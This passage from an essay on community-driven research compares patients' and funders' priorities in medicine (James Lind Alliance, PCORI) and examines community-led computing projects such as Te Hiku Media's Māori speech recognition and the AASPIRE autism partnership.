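Taking part without influence can also do harm. Abdalla and Abdalla quote an earlier complaint that the Partnership's links with universities and nonprofits, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, served "a legitimating function". Companies could point to these members as a sign of broad support whether or not they took the members' advice. A group offered a seat could therefore ask whether it can add agenda items, vote on the result and get a written answer when the others reject its advice.

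### Undone science

When affected people have no influence over the agenda, some of the research they want may never happen. *Undone Science* (2010), by the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues, examines how this happens. In one case, people living near oil refineries and chemical plants used cheap samplers called buckets to collect air when it smelled bad, then had a laboratory test it. A bucket captures a few minutes of air, but official limits often apply to averages over a day or a year. Regulators could therefore reply that a high reading did not show that a plant had broken the rules.

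The residents wanted to know how short bursts of pollution were affecting them. Nobody had much reason to find out, because regulators could not use the answer under the official standards. The standards determined which measurements counted, as a benchmark does in AI.

In the early 1990s, environmental groups wanted industry to phase out chlorine-based chemicals as a class, and a US–Canadian commission on the Great Lakes made a similar recommendation. Regulators continued to assess the chemicals one at a time. There are thousands of them, so most received little study, and the broader question of how industry could manage without them received less support. The chemical industry reasonably objected that these compounds differ greatly and that some are valuable medicines. But research on alternatives could have helped show which ones industry needed.

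The term "undone science" has a weakness, because most imaginable research has not been done, and a group's demand for a study does not make it a good use of money. To show that an agenda neglects affected people, a researcher has to find out what they want studied and compare it with what scientists are studying. Researchers have rarely done this in computing but have done it repeatedly in medicine.

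### From knee pain to the James Lind Alliance

The best-known early comparison concerned osteoarthritis of the knee, a painful wearing of the joint. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) reviewed published and unpublished studies of treatments and found that 59 percent were about drugs and 26 percent about surgery. They then held focus groups and surveyed people who use such research, including patients and doctors. Of the 67 who replied, 36 percent ranked knee replacement as the top priority for research, and 21 percent chose education and advice.

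The survey included only 67 people, and researchers were already studying surgery, the category that includes their most popular choice, knee replacement. The mismatch was clearer for drugs, which dominated the research even though patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for more drug trials.

This finding helped to inspire the James Lind Alliance, a British nonprofit initiative that began in 2004. It helps patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. Each condition has its own partnership, which raises its own money and cannot take it from companies. The procedure has five main steps:

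1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group and decide what the partnership will cover.
2. The group runs an open survey, asking people with experience of the condition what they would like research to answer.
3. An information specialist combines similar questions and checks them against reviews of existing research. Questions that research has already answered come off the list.
4. Patients, carers and clinicians vote on the remaining questions, usually online, to produce a shortlist of up to 30.
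5. At a final workshop, small mixed groups discuss and rank the shortlist in up to three rounds. Organisers change the groups between rounds and combine their rankings, and everyone then meets to agree on a top ten.

Neutral facilitators run the workshop and try to keep the professionals from dominating the discussion. Checking the questions against existing research gives the list more authority than an opinion poll, because a funder cannot dismiss a question as already answered.

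A Canadian project on kidney dialysis used the same method. Its survey drew 173 patients, 107 health professionals and 37 carers, and 34 people attended the workshop, according to *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* (Jun, Manns and colleagues, 2015). The participants' top ten research priorities included the causes and treatment of itching, which can make life miserable for people on dialysis.

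More than 150 partnerships have published lists of research priorities, as Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. Some partnerships say that funding moved towards their priorities, though no funder has to follow the lists. Other partnerships had trouble finding time and money or including a wide enough range of people.

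### What patients want and what researchers study

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments mentioned in the priorities of the Alliance's first 14 partnerships with those tested in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited people in Britain. The table gives the corrected shares that Crowe and colleagues published six months later.

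| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and similar products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, therapy, exercise, diet, services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The difference between commercial and non-commercial trials is what one would expect if companies mostly study products they can sell. But drugs were also twice as common in non-commercial trials as in the priorities, so company sponsorship does not fully explain the mismatch between trials and priorities. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, and point out that drug trials are usually easier to design, run and interpret than trials of physiotherapy or a new way of running a clinic.

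The true gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. The 14 partnerships covered conditions such as eczema, stroke and tinnitus, while the trials could be about any illness. Crowe and colleagues also classed a priority as "other" if it named no treatment, including a question about reducing weight gain in schizophrenia, although the answer might be a drug. The shares also count treatments, not money or need. A question about a drug might require several trials, and a question about a leaflet only one.

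A list of priorities for asthma research changed the agenda. Patients wanted research on breathing exercises, and Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British group of respiratory researchers, said that without the partnership nobody would have noticed how much support the subject had. A funder then paid for a trial. In 2018 a British trial with 655 participants found that breathing exercises improved people's quality of life but not their lung function. Researchers who measured only lung function would have missed this benefit.

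Patients can change how researchers measure success as well as what they study. *It's not evidence, it's insight*, a study of how Britain's NICE assesses treatments, describes an appraisal of a drug for psoriasis, a skin disease. Trials often measured how much of the affected skin had cleared, but patients said they cared more about where the psoriasis was and whether other people could see it.

Newer studies have mostly measured how much research addresses a particular list of priorities. Jun and colleagues looked at dialysis research from 2010 to 2013 and found that 17 percent of published studies, 23 percent of registered trials and 21 percent of funded projects addressed one of the top ten Canadian priorities. None of the 70 funded projects dealt with itching. In South Africa's Western Cape, *Mapping the gap* found that 24 percent of emergency care research addressed priorities that local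 experts and others had agreed on.

It is hard to say whether a fifth or a quarter is too low, because no study establishes the right share and nobody would want all dialysis research to address only ten questions. The uneven attention to the ten is more revealing. Some received almost none, while others received a good deal.

The most recent comparison covers childhood cancer. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) sorts 452 British research projects funded since 2020 by which of a partnership's 23 priorities they addressed. Of the £113 million these projects received, £94 million went to those that addressed the first priority, more effective and kinder treatments, though some of them addressed other priorities too. Funders and families therefore agreed on the most important question.

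Five priorities received no money from the 30 funders in the study. One was the children's own first choice, how to make hospital a better experience through improvements such as better food, internet, toys and visiting hours. The children's preferences were represented in the ranking, with this question sixth overall and four of their five favourites in the top ten, but funders passed over the question when they later chose projects.

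A hospital can buy toys and change its visiting hours without a research grant, so the lack of research does not show that nobody helped. Laboratory work also costs more than interviewing children about food, so comparing spending could overstate the imbalance. But the imbalance is also large by number of projects, with 365 addressing better treatments and none addressing hospital life. At an earlier meeting with 16 of the funding organisations, representatives thought their funding largely matched what they should fund.

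*Cutting the research pie*, a study of priorities for research on the psychological and social effects of blood cancer, found that patients, carers and health professionals broadly agreed. This suggests that health professionals can sometimes speak for patients, though it does not show that funders support those priorities.

### Patients on review panels

A list of priorities is only advice, but patients on a review panel help decide who gets funded. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which the US Congress authorised in 2010, funds studies that compare treatments and includes patients among its reviewers. Fleurence and colleagues (2014) analysed PCORI's first regular round of awards, from November 2012.

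Scientists first scored all 480 proposals. The highest-scoring ones then went to panels that included 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other people with a stake in the research, such as clinicians and representatives of patient groups. The scientists' scores agreed little with those of the patients and others before the panels met, but the scores moved closer together after discussion. Of the 25 proposals with the best final scores, only 13 had been in the top 25 when only scientists had scored them.

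The 12 changes cannot all be credited to patients, because the second stage also brought further scrutiny by scientists and a face-to-face discussion, either of which could have changed the ranking. Expert reviewers often disagree even when no patients are present. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A fair test of patients' influence would be to send the same proposals to panels with and without patients.

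The PCORI results show that a large funder can include patients without reducing the review to a dispute between patients and scientists. But the growing agreement may mean that scientists learned what mattered to patients, or that patients deferred to the people with doctorates. Fleurence and colleagues could not yet tell whether the funded research turned out better.

### Scientists or citizens

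*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, a systematic review, gives two reasons for involving patients. They have a right to help decide what scientists study because they bear the burden of disease. Involving them may also lead to research that doctors are more likely to use. The first reason would apply even if patients' involvement did not improve the research, but the evidence for the second is still incomplete.

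The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting scientists choose their own problems. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together. They work fastest if each watches the others and looks for the next piece that fits. A manager who gave them instructions would slow them down, because nobody can know in advance where the next piece will go. No scientist understands the whole of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgments maintain common standards.

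Polanyi also argued that people who try to direct science towards useful results cannot foresee them. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Seven months later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which Polanyi considered an application of the theory.

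This is a good reason to let scientists spend some public money as they choose, but it is less persuasive for research on an existing welfare system or knee treatment, where the users and possible uses are already known. Polanyi's scientists also seem freer than most researchers. If a company holds the data and an agency writes the solicitation, keeping citizens off the panel does not necessarily let scientists choose their own research.

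British medical research offers some evidence of what scientists study when they choose the topics themselves. Crowe and colleagues describe a comparison of trials that the main public and charitable funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. Health departments and the National Health Service mostly chose the questions, then asked for proposals. Their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness, so in this case government steering broadened the agenda.

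The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a different standard in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its actual agenda matches the one that a hypothetical group representing the range of views in a society would choose. Experts first tell the group what science has found and what further research might achieve. The representatives then listen to each other's needs, revise their own wishes and agree on priorities, while experts estimate which projects could meet those priorities.

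Kitcher does not want uninformed people to vote on research, so the objection that citizens lack expertise has little force against him. Experts would still judge whether a method could work, and citizens would judge whether the result was worth having. The greater difficulty is that the group is imaginary, so nobody can check what it would choose. Any real attempt to assemble it would give a great deal of power to whoever selected and briefed the representatives. A James Lind Alliance partnership is perhaps a small, imperfect version of Kitcher's idea, limited to one illness and to people who already know it well.

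Representation alone does not protect minorities. Suppose a funder can pay for five of ten projects, and 100 representatives each vote for five. Eighty of them want projects A to E, and 20 want F to J. Projects A to E each get 80 votes and the others get 20, so the minority gets nothing. If the funder instead divides the projects in proportion to the representatives, the minority gets one. Kitcher expects his representatives to take account of each other's needs, but a real funder would be wiser to reserve some money for minorities' projects than to rely on this.

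Advocacy groups can speak for minorities, but usually nobody outside the group has elected them, and they may have sponsors. McCoy and colleagues (2017) found that at least 83 percent of 104 large US patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. These are reasons to ask community representatives about their funding and to choose several with different views. They are not strong reasons to leave the decision to professors, who are also unelected and many of whom have company ties.

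### The workshop's proposals to funders

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend that funders of computing research involve community members before publishing a solicitation, including on the committees that help draft it. They want funders to seek community expertise for review panels, much as funders now seek a mix of institutions and seniority levels. In their view, solicitations for research that affects communities should encourage or require community members as co-investigators and let them lead projects. They also recommend that reviewers give community participation about as much weight as intellectual merit, and that solicitations cover research on the effects of technologies as well as research to improve those technologies.

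The wider scope is the easiest of these changes to defend. It would let a researcher ask whether a welfare office should use a prediction system at all, and the funder would not first have to decide who speaks for people on benefits. But the proposal would still have to win funding, and a panel of machine-learning specialists might see little merit in it, so the change would probably work best with a broader panel.

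The wording of a funding programme's scope also matters. In *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy*, Delgado and Levy criticise the National Science Foundation for telling applicants to its AI institutes not to focus mainly on applying AI. They propose federal money for teams of technical experts, local organisations and community members to study whether and how AI could help with problems that communities identify. This would give communities more choice than most AI programmes do, but a team with an AI grant might still find it awkward to report that the solution didn't involve AI, for example that a clinic needed longer opening hours.

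PCORI's experience suggests that the proposal for community reviewers is at least feasible. They can work alongside technical reviewers. For example, a computer scientist can judge whether a tenant screening model would work, and a tenant can point out that applicants have no way to correct their records. The funder should pay community reviewers, as the workshop recommends, or only people with spare time or an employer's support will be able to serve. It should also exclude reviewers whose organisations stand to gain from a grant, as it would exclude an academic with the same conflict of interest.

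A general requirement for community co-investigators is riskier because it could encourage more tokenism. One workshop participant described finding their organisation listed as a collaborator in a proposal, although the researchers had never contacted it. Others complained that researchers repeatedly chose the same few people to represent a whole group, sometimes because those people's views were close to the researchers' own. Before scoring a proposal, a funder could ask each partner whether it had helped choose the question and how much of the budget it would receive.

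To apply the requirement, someone also has to decide which research affects communities. A study of one city's benefits system clearly does. Computer vision researchers whose paper describes people as "objects" might say that their work does not, and a new sorting algorithm could affect almost everyone slightly. Starting with programmes about particular uses, such as housing or policing, would be more practical than requiring a community partner for every mathematics project.

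### What medicine can tell computing

The medical studies give computing researchers good reason to check their own agenda. They show that research can differ from what its users want even when no company pays for it, and that ordinary people can reduce hundreds of suggestions to a usable list of priorities. They also show that publishing a list does not by itself change what gets funded. The studies do not show how large the gap is in computing, or whether a community's choices would lead to better results.

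Computing also has a problem that medicine mostly avoids, which is that participants may disagree about the goal itself. Patients and clinicians may disagree about treatments, but they usually want the patient to get better. Landlords and tenants may want opposite things from a screening system, and some people want the police to stop using a system that officers want to improve. If organisers asked such opposed groups to agree on a single top ten, they might get a list of bland questions that nobody objected to. Separate lists would at least show where the groups disagree.

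As a small first test, a computing funder could ask people who claim a particular benefit what they want to know about the systems that assess them. It could then remove the questions that research has already answered and ask claimants and front-line staff to rank the rest. Researchers could compare the resulting list with the public summaries of government grants, as Bish and colleagues did for childhood cancer. Some of the questions might have nothing to do with computing, such as why calls to the benefits office go unanswered, and the funder would need another programme or agency to take these up.

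## How community-first research is carried out, and where it fails

Once people on benefits have ranked their questions, someone still has to find partners, pay for the work, collect data and decide who may use the results. The community can lose its influence at any of these steps, even if the research began with its question. Two long-running projects keep that influence in different ways. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, runs its own research and hires the engineers it needs. In the Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE), based in the United States, autistic people and university researchers share control.

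### Choosing the question and the partners

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station belonging to five iwi, or tribes. According to its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and confirmed its mission to spread the form of Māori spoken in their homelands. Staff later began transcribing interviews with elders so that people could study local expressions, but doing this by hand was slow and the archive held thousands of hours of audio. In 2018 Te Hiku won public money to develop software that could process Māori.

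The elders had therefore set the goal years before the speech recognition project began, and hiring more typists would also have helped achieve it. Scoop reports that Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, does not expect technology to save the language.

AASPIRE started in 2006 with Christina Nicolaidis, a physician and researcher whose son is autistic, and Dora Raymaker, an autistic activist who later became an academic. They reviewed the records of 119 meetings and 21 grant proposals to write *The AASPIRE practice-based guidelines for the inclusion of autistic adults in research* (Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, 2019).

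Their first difficulty was deciding who the community was. Te Hiku has trustees who represent the five iwi, but autistic people have no equivalent representatives. In a talk, Nicolaidis (2011) asked whether the community meant autistic people, their families or the professionals who work with them. The answer matters because autistic adults and the parents of autistic children often disagree. Nicolaidis warns in *AASPIRE addresses adult autism research* that many projects claim to work with the community but include only family members.

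AASPIRE chooses its community partners for what they know, much as it would choose academic colleagues. It tries to balance leaders of autistic organisations with other autistic adults, and made a special effort to recruit people who lived in group homes, needed a lot of support or were not white. This makes it harder for a few self-appointed representatives to speak for everyone. But the partnership also looks for people who are likely to help a project succeed, so it may hear less from those who think the project shouldn't exist.

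Some autistic researchers would rather not share control with non-autistic people. *‘Building our own house’ as an insider-only Community-Partnered Participatory Research Council* describes a group whose members are all autistic. Such a group avoids disputes with non-autistic academics, though its members can still disagree with each other.

AASPIRE also writes down what it expects of partners when it recruits them. A funder that asked for such a document, signed by both sides, would have caught the proposal that listed an organisation as a collaborator without its knowledge.

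### Pay and the power to object

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that one participant in the 2023 workshop on community-driven research had spent many unpaid hours reviewing an academic paper about sex workers. The reviewer explained how the paper could do harm and suggested changes, but it was published without any of them, and the reviewer had no way to challenge this. Payment alone would not have fixed the problem, because the reviewer also had no influence over the result. The workshop recommended paying people, agreeing on goals and roles at the start, letting community members lead, and setting out what happens if someone breaks the agreement or causes harm. People should also be able to leave at any time.

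Under AASPIRE's rule, a project that has money for academics, staff or study participants also pays its community partners. Each request for help states the fee, if any, so partners who get nothing have at least chosen to volunteer. The rule can be hard to follow because funders such as the National Science Foundation have well-established ways to pay students but place more restrictions on paying other people.

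Payment can also pressure people. Someone who needs money for food may not feel free to refuse a researcher's offer to buy their data. Paying people for the time they have already given, even if they then withdraw, would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

AASPIRE has held meetings by text chat since 2007. This made it easier for autistic partners to take part, and non-autistic members learned what it was like to communicate in a way they did not prefer. Partners also help rewrite the questionnaires. Some found the answer "most of the time" too vague and suggested "80%–90% of the time", but others were uncomfortable with the mathematics. The group kept the words and added a picture of a cylinder 80% full.

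Early on, grant reviewers doubted that autistic adults could be research partners. When AASPIRE showed that they could, reviewers often assumed that its partners were not "truly disabled". Either way, reviewers had a reason to discount what the partners said. Nicolaidis and colleagues write that reviewers have since become much more positive.

By 2019 the AASPIRE partnership had completed six federally funded studies, so sharing control with community partners is feasible. It is harder to say how much sharing control improved the research, because the guidelines come from people who ran or took part in the projects, seven of them autistic, and the guidelines do not compare AASPIRE with a similar team that had no community partners.

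### Ten days of recordings

To build a speech recogniser, Te Hiku needed many recordings of people reading known sentences. It first explained the project to elders and recorded them, because it most wanted to transcribe their speech. It also needed recordings of learners, children and middle-aged people, so it then ran a public campaign. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That is an average of about seven minutes per person.

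NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the story because Te Hiku uses its software, but *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) had already given the same figures for the hours and days. Te Hiku credits the trust it had built over decades of broadcasting. A university team with the same software but without that history would probably have collected much less.

In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's staff report that their training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours while the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27 to 10 percent. They also switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra data alone. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that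 mixes Māori and English.

The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, citing Time magazine, adds that Te Hiku's system outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku measured its 10 percent error rate on sentences it had chosen itself, so that figure is not enough to confirm the claim.

### A better score and a worse model

In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". They say *whakarongo*, "to listen", as "hakarongo", but the spelling stays the same. Te Hiku's earlier models spelled such words correctly. Then the team trained a new version that made fewer errors overall but sometimes wrote the northern pronunciation as nonsense, such as "haka mua" for *whakamua*, "forward".

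A lower overall error rate can easily hide a problem like this. Suppose 5 percent of the test words come from northern speakers, and a new model cuts the error rate for everyone else from 12 to 9 percent but raises it for northern speakers from 10 to 40 percent. The overall rate still falls, from 11.9 to about 10.6 percent.

Te Hiku's two or three language specialists read the transcripts as well as the scores, and they held back the new version of the model. It also confused two short words, *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists did not treat this as a reason for delay because the sentences were still grammatical.

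The engineers suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English recordings they had added, in which an "h" sound is normally spelled with an "h". To balance these, they added about 90 hours from Te Hiku's public recording project, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. The next version handled the northern pronunciation well enough for release, and its error rate was even lower. Any company could hire language specialists to read transcripts, but Te Hiku's specialists could also stop the release, and the organisation answered to the people whose speech the model had got wrong.

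### Who owns the results

Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It promises to manage them according to Māori custom and to return any benefit to the people they came from, and it does not claim to own them. The licence also forbids using Te Hiku's tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku does not release Māori data openly, and anyone who wants to use the data has to ask.

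This conflicts with the rules of many funders, which require researchers to make their data and software public. Te Hiku replies that most Māori do not have the resources to benefit from open technology, so free release would mainly help those who do. The workshop report also puts community ownership ahead of open access, but Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku took part in the workshop, so the two views are not independent.

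One objection is that Te Hiku built its first model on an open design from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and now gives less back. But publishing software is different from publishing recordings of other people's grandparents. A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot fully check Te Hiku's accuracy without its data. Researchers have the same complaint about Meta, but secrecy matters less at Te Hiku because it has much less power over other people. Te Hiku could also let an independent group test the model on new recordings without opening the archive.

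Te Hiku built its own website and transcription tool partly to avoid uploading recordings to large companies. It objected that Google's terms let Google create new works from uploaded content, which might include training AI systems to sell. But Te Hiku is willing to use companies' software, including NVIDIA's, as long as it keeps the recordings. Te Hiku's licence cannot stop a company from finding Māori speech elsewhere. In 2023 Te Hiku criticised OpenAI for training its Whisper speech recogniser on Māori audio from the web without permission.

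Other Māori organisations have chosen to work with large companies. Tukaki reported in *#tereo* (July 2026) that Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, had worked with Google to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names. Jones prefers investment in Māori-led organisations and wants to judge language technology by Māori standards, not global benchmarks. The commission is a national public body, while Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, so a researcher who consulted only one could misjudge what "the Māori community" wants. Blind people have also disagreed about tools that describe faces.

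Te Hiku's licence has spread more easily than a speech model could. A New Zealand government laboratory uses it by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Organisations can also write conditions for a single project. *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, lists conditions for recordings used in a collaboration with Te Hiku. These conditions cover only material that had already been broadcast and rule out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties agreed.

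AASPIRE's community partners share ownership of the results mainly as co-authors. On a related project, some partners had difficulty reading, so the team made a table with each paragraph of the draft next to a plain-language version. The team and the partners read the plain version together, and the partners suggested changes to the content. This takes longer than asking for a signature, but it gives the partners some control over what appears under their names.

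### Slow work and short grants

A team that spends the first year of a three-year grant getting to know its partners has two years left for the research. It may also have to wait for ethics approval whenever the partners improve the study. Nicolaidis says community projects send ethics boards far more changes than other projects do, because the partners are still helping to design the study. The workshop therefore asked funders to pay for longer projects and not to judge them only by publications.

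Te Hiku was lucky to win a seven-year government grant for language technology in 2019. It was the only recipient in that round that was not a university. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist working on a separate Māori voice model, wanted its guardians to be outside the university. A company donated web hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

Funders can also stop supporting a whole field. The US Defense Department gave its autism research programme $15 million in each of the five years before 2025, but autism was not among the programmes funded that year, according to Time's *Trump Administration Cuts Funding for Autism Research*. Even if a laboratory may recover from such a gap, community partners who have lost their income may not be willing to start again.

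The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) tries to give such work more stable support outside large companies. Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. It started with about $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Two early employees, Dylan Baker and Alex Hanna, described its approach in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They advise funders to ask whether the research team includes affected people, whether those people are paid and keep ownership of the results, and whether the problem needs AI at all.

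In one of DAIR's first projects, Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a segregated South African township, led the labelling of satellite images to show how far neighbourhoods had changed since apartheid. The dataset took years to build. Another DAIR researcher, Milagros Miceli, studied low-paid workers in Argentina and Bulgaria who label data for AI systems. Miceli later helped start the Data Workers' Inquiry, published from 2024, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces.

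This output is much smaller than a company laboratory's, but some of it addresses questions that a company would have little reason to fund. But foundation money has its own influence. Ford sponsored the series in which Baker and Hanna's article appeared, and MacArthur sponsored the workshop that Gebru helped to organise.

Results from one community may not apply to another. Knowledge of northern Māori pronunciation is of little use to someone building a speech recogniser for Welsh, though checking transcripts by dialect would still be useful. Some members of a community may also find it easier to take part than others. When AASPIRE ran surveys only online and in writing, as many autistic adults preferred, people with little formal education were underrepresented. Adding in-person interviews and a read-aloud option brought in more of them.

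### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Most evidence about community-led work comes from people describing their own projects. Community Partners in Care, a trial of depression services, is a rare direct test of such work. Its leaders included academics and Loretta Jones, who ran a community health organisation in South Los Angeles. Wells, Jones and colleagues published the first results in 2013.

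The researchers recruited about 90 programmes in Hollywood and South Los Angeles, from clinics and homeless services to churches and parks, and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Programmes in the first group received technical support, including online training in treating depression. Those in the second received the same basic materials but met over several months to plan together, adapting the training and deciding how to share the work. The researchers then followed 1,018 clients with symptoms of depression, most of them Black or Latino and many of them poor.

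After six months, clients of the programmes that had planned together reported better mental-health-related quality of life and more physical activity. They were also less likely to have stayed in hospital for mental health or addiction problems, and fewer had risk factors for homelessness. The two groups did not differ significantly in employment or antidepressant use.

Most of these benefits did not last, or at least became harder to detect. A follow-up paper in 2014 found that the six-month advantage in quality of life depended on the statistical model and that the evidence at twelve months was mixed. After three years there was no significant difference in depression or mental-health-related quality of life, though clients in the planning group had somewhat better physical health and had spent fewer nights in hospital for mental health problems.

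The trial is good evidence that community planning can work at least as well as expert support, and perhaps better for a time. The comparison was demanding because the other programmes also got real help. But the trial tested how to organise services whose treatments already existed, not how to do technology research, so it cannot show whether a community would choose better research questions or build a better AI system.

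### How often participation stops at consultation

Te Hiku and AASPIRE are unusual. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They distinguished four levels of participation: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. Most projects were at or near the level of consultation. Researchers asked people about their preferences or about particular features, but rarely let them decide what a system was for or whether to build it.

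Newer evidence from autism research is similar. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* (Tan, den Houting and colleagues, 2026) examined 382 studies published between 2001 and 2023. Consultation was the most common level of involvement, at 31 percent. Community members led 5 percent of the studies and fully controlled 1 percent. A third of the studies involved no autistic people, only relatives, professionals or others. Community members helped with study design in 73 percent of the studies but with analysis in only 33 percent.

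The scale may be a little harsh, because Tan and colleagues judged involvement partly by how many stages of the research community members took part in. If autistic people chose the question and could stop the project but left the statistics to someone else, the study would fall below co-production, in a category the review calls tokenistic. The review also relies on researchers' accounts of their own projects, which may have made involvement sound deeper than it was. Still, interviews in *From ivory tower to inclusion* are consistent with the review's main finding. The 20 interviewees, all involved in Australian autism research, described academics keeping control while community members' roles tended towards tokenism.

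Journals can get researchers to report more community involvement without giving community members more power. In 2021 the journal *Autism* began to require a statement on community involvement, and the share of articles reporting some rose from 10 to 55 percent. Most of the reported involvement was consultation. The journal dropped the requirement in 2024.

### When the goal is already fixed

Critics said nonprofit members lent legitimacy to the Partnership on AI, and consultation can do the same for a single project. Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). For example, a welfare office could ask claimants about the wording of a fraud-detection system's letters, without asking whether they would prefer to have no system, and then announce that it had designed the system with them.

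Limited participation can improve a system that someone is going to build anyway. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models.

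The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build a chatbot, and they were a sample of the general public, not a community of affected people. But refusing to take part would not have stopped the company, and disabled users may be slightly better off because of the extra principle. The case for taking part is weaker when a refusal might stop the project, because the organisers then need the participants' approval more than their advice.

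Researchers can avoid some of the harm by telling community members which decisions are still open to them. One of AASPIRE's partners had joined another project that promised shared control, and became angry after learning that community members could only advise. For a study of pregnancy, AASPIRE researchers chose a more limited arrangement, in which an advisory board of autistic women and women with intellectual disabilities commented at six points. Nicolaidis and colleagues call this consultation and do not claim that the board ran the study. A team translating Facebook into a minority language could similarly ask its speakers to correct the translations, but it should not cite their help as evidence that they wanted Facebook.
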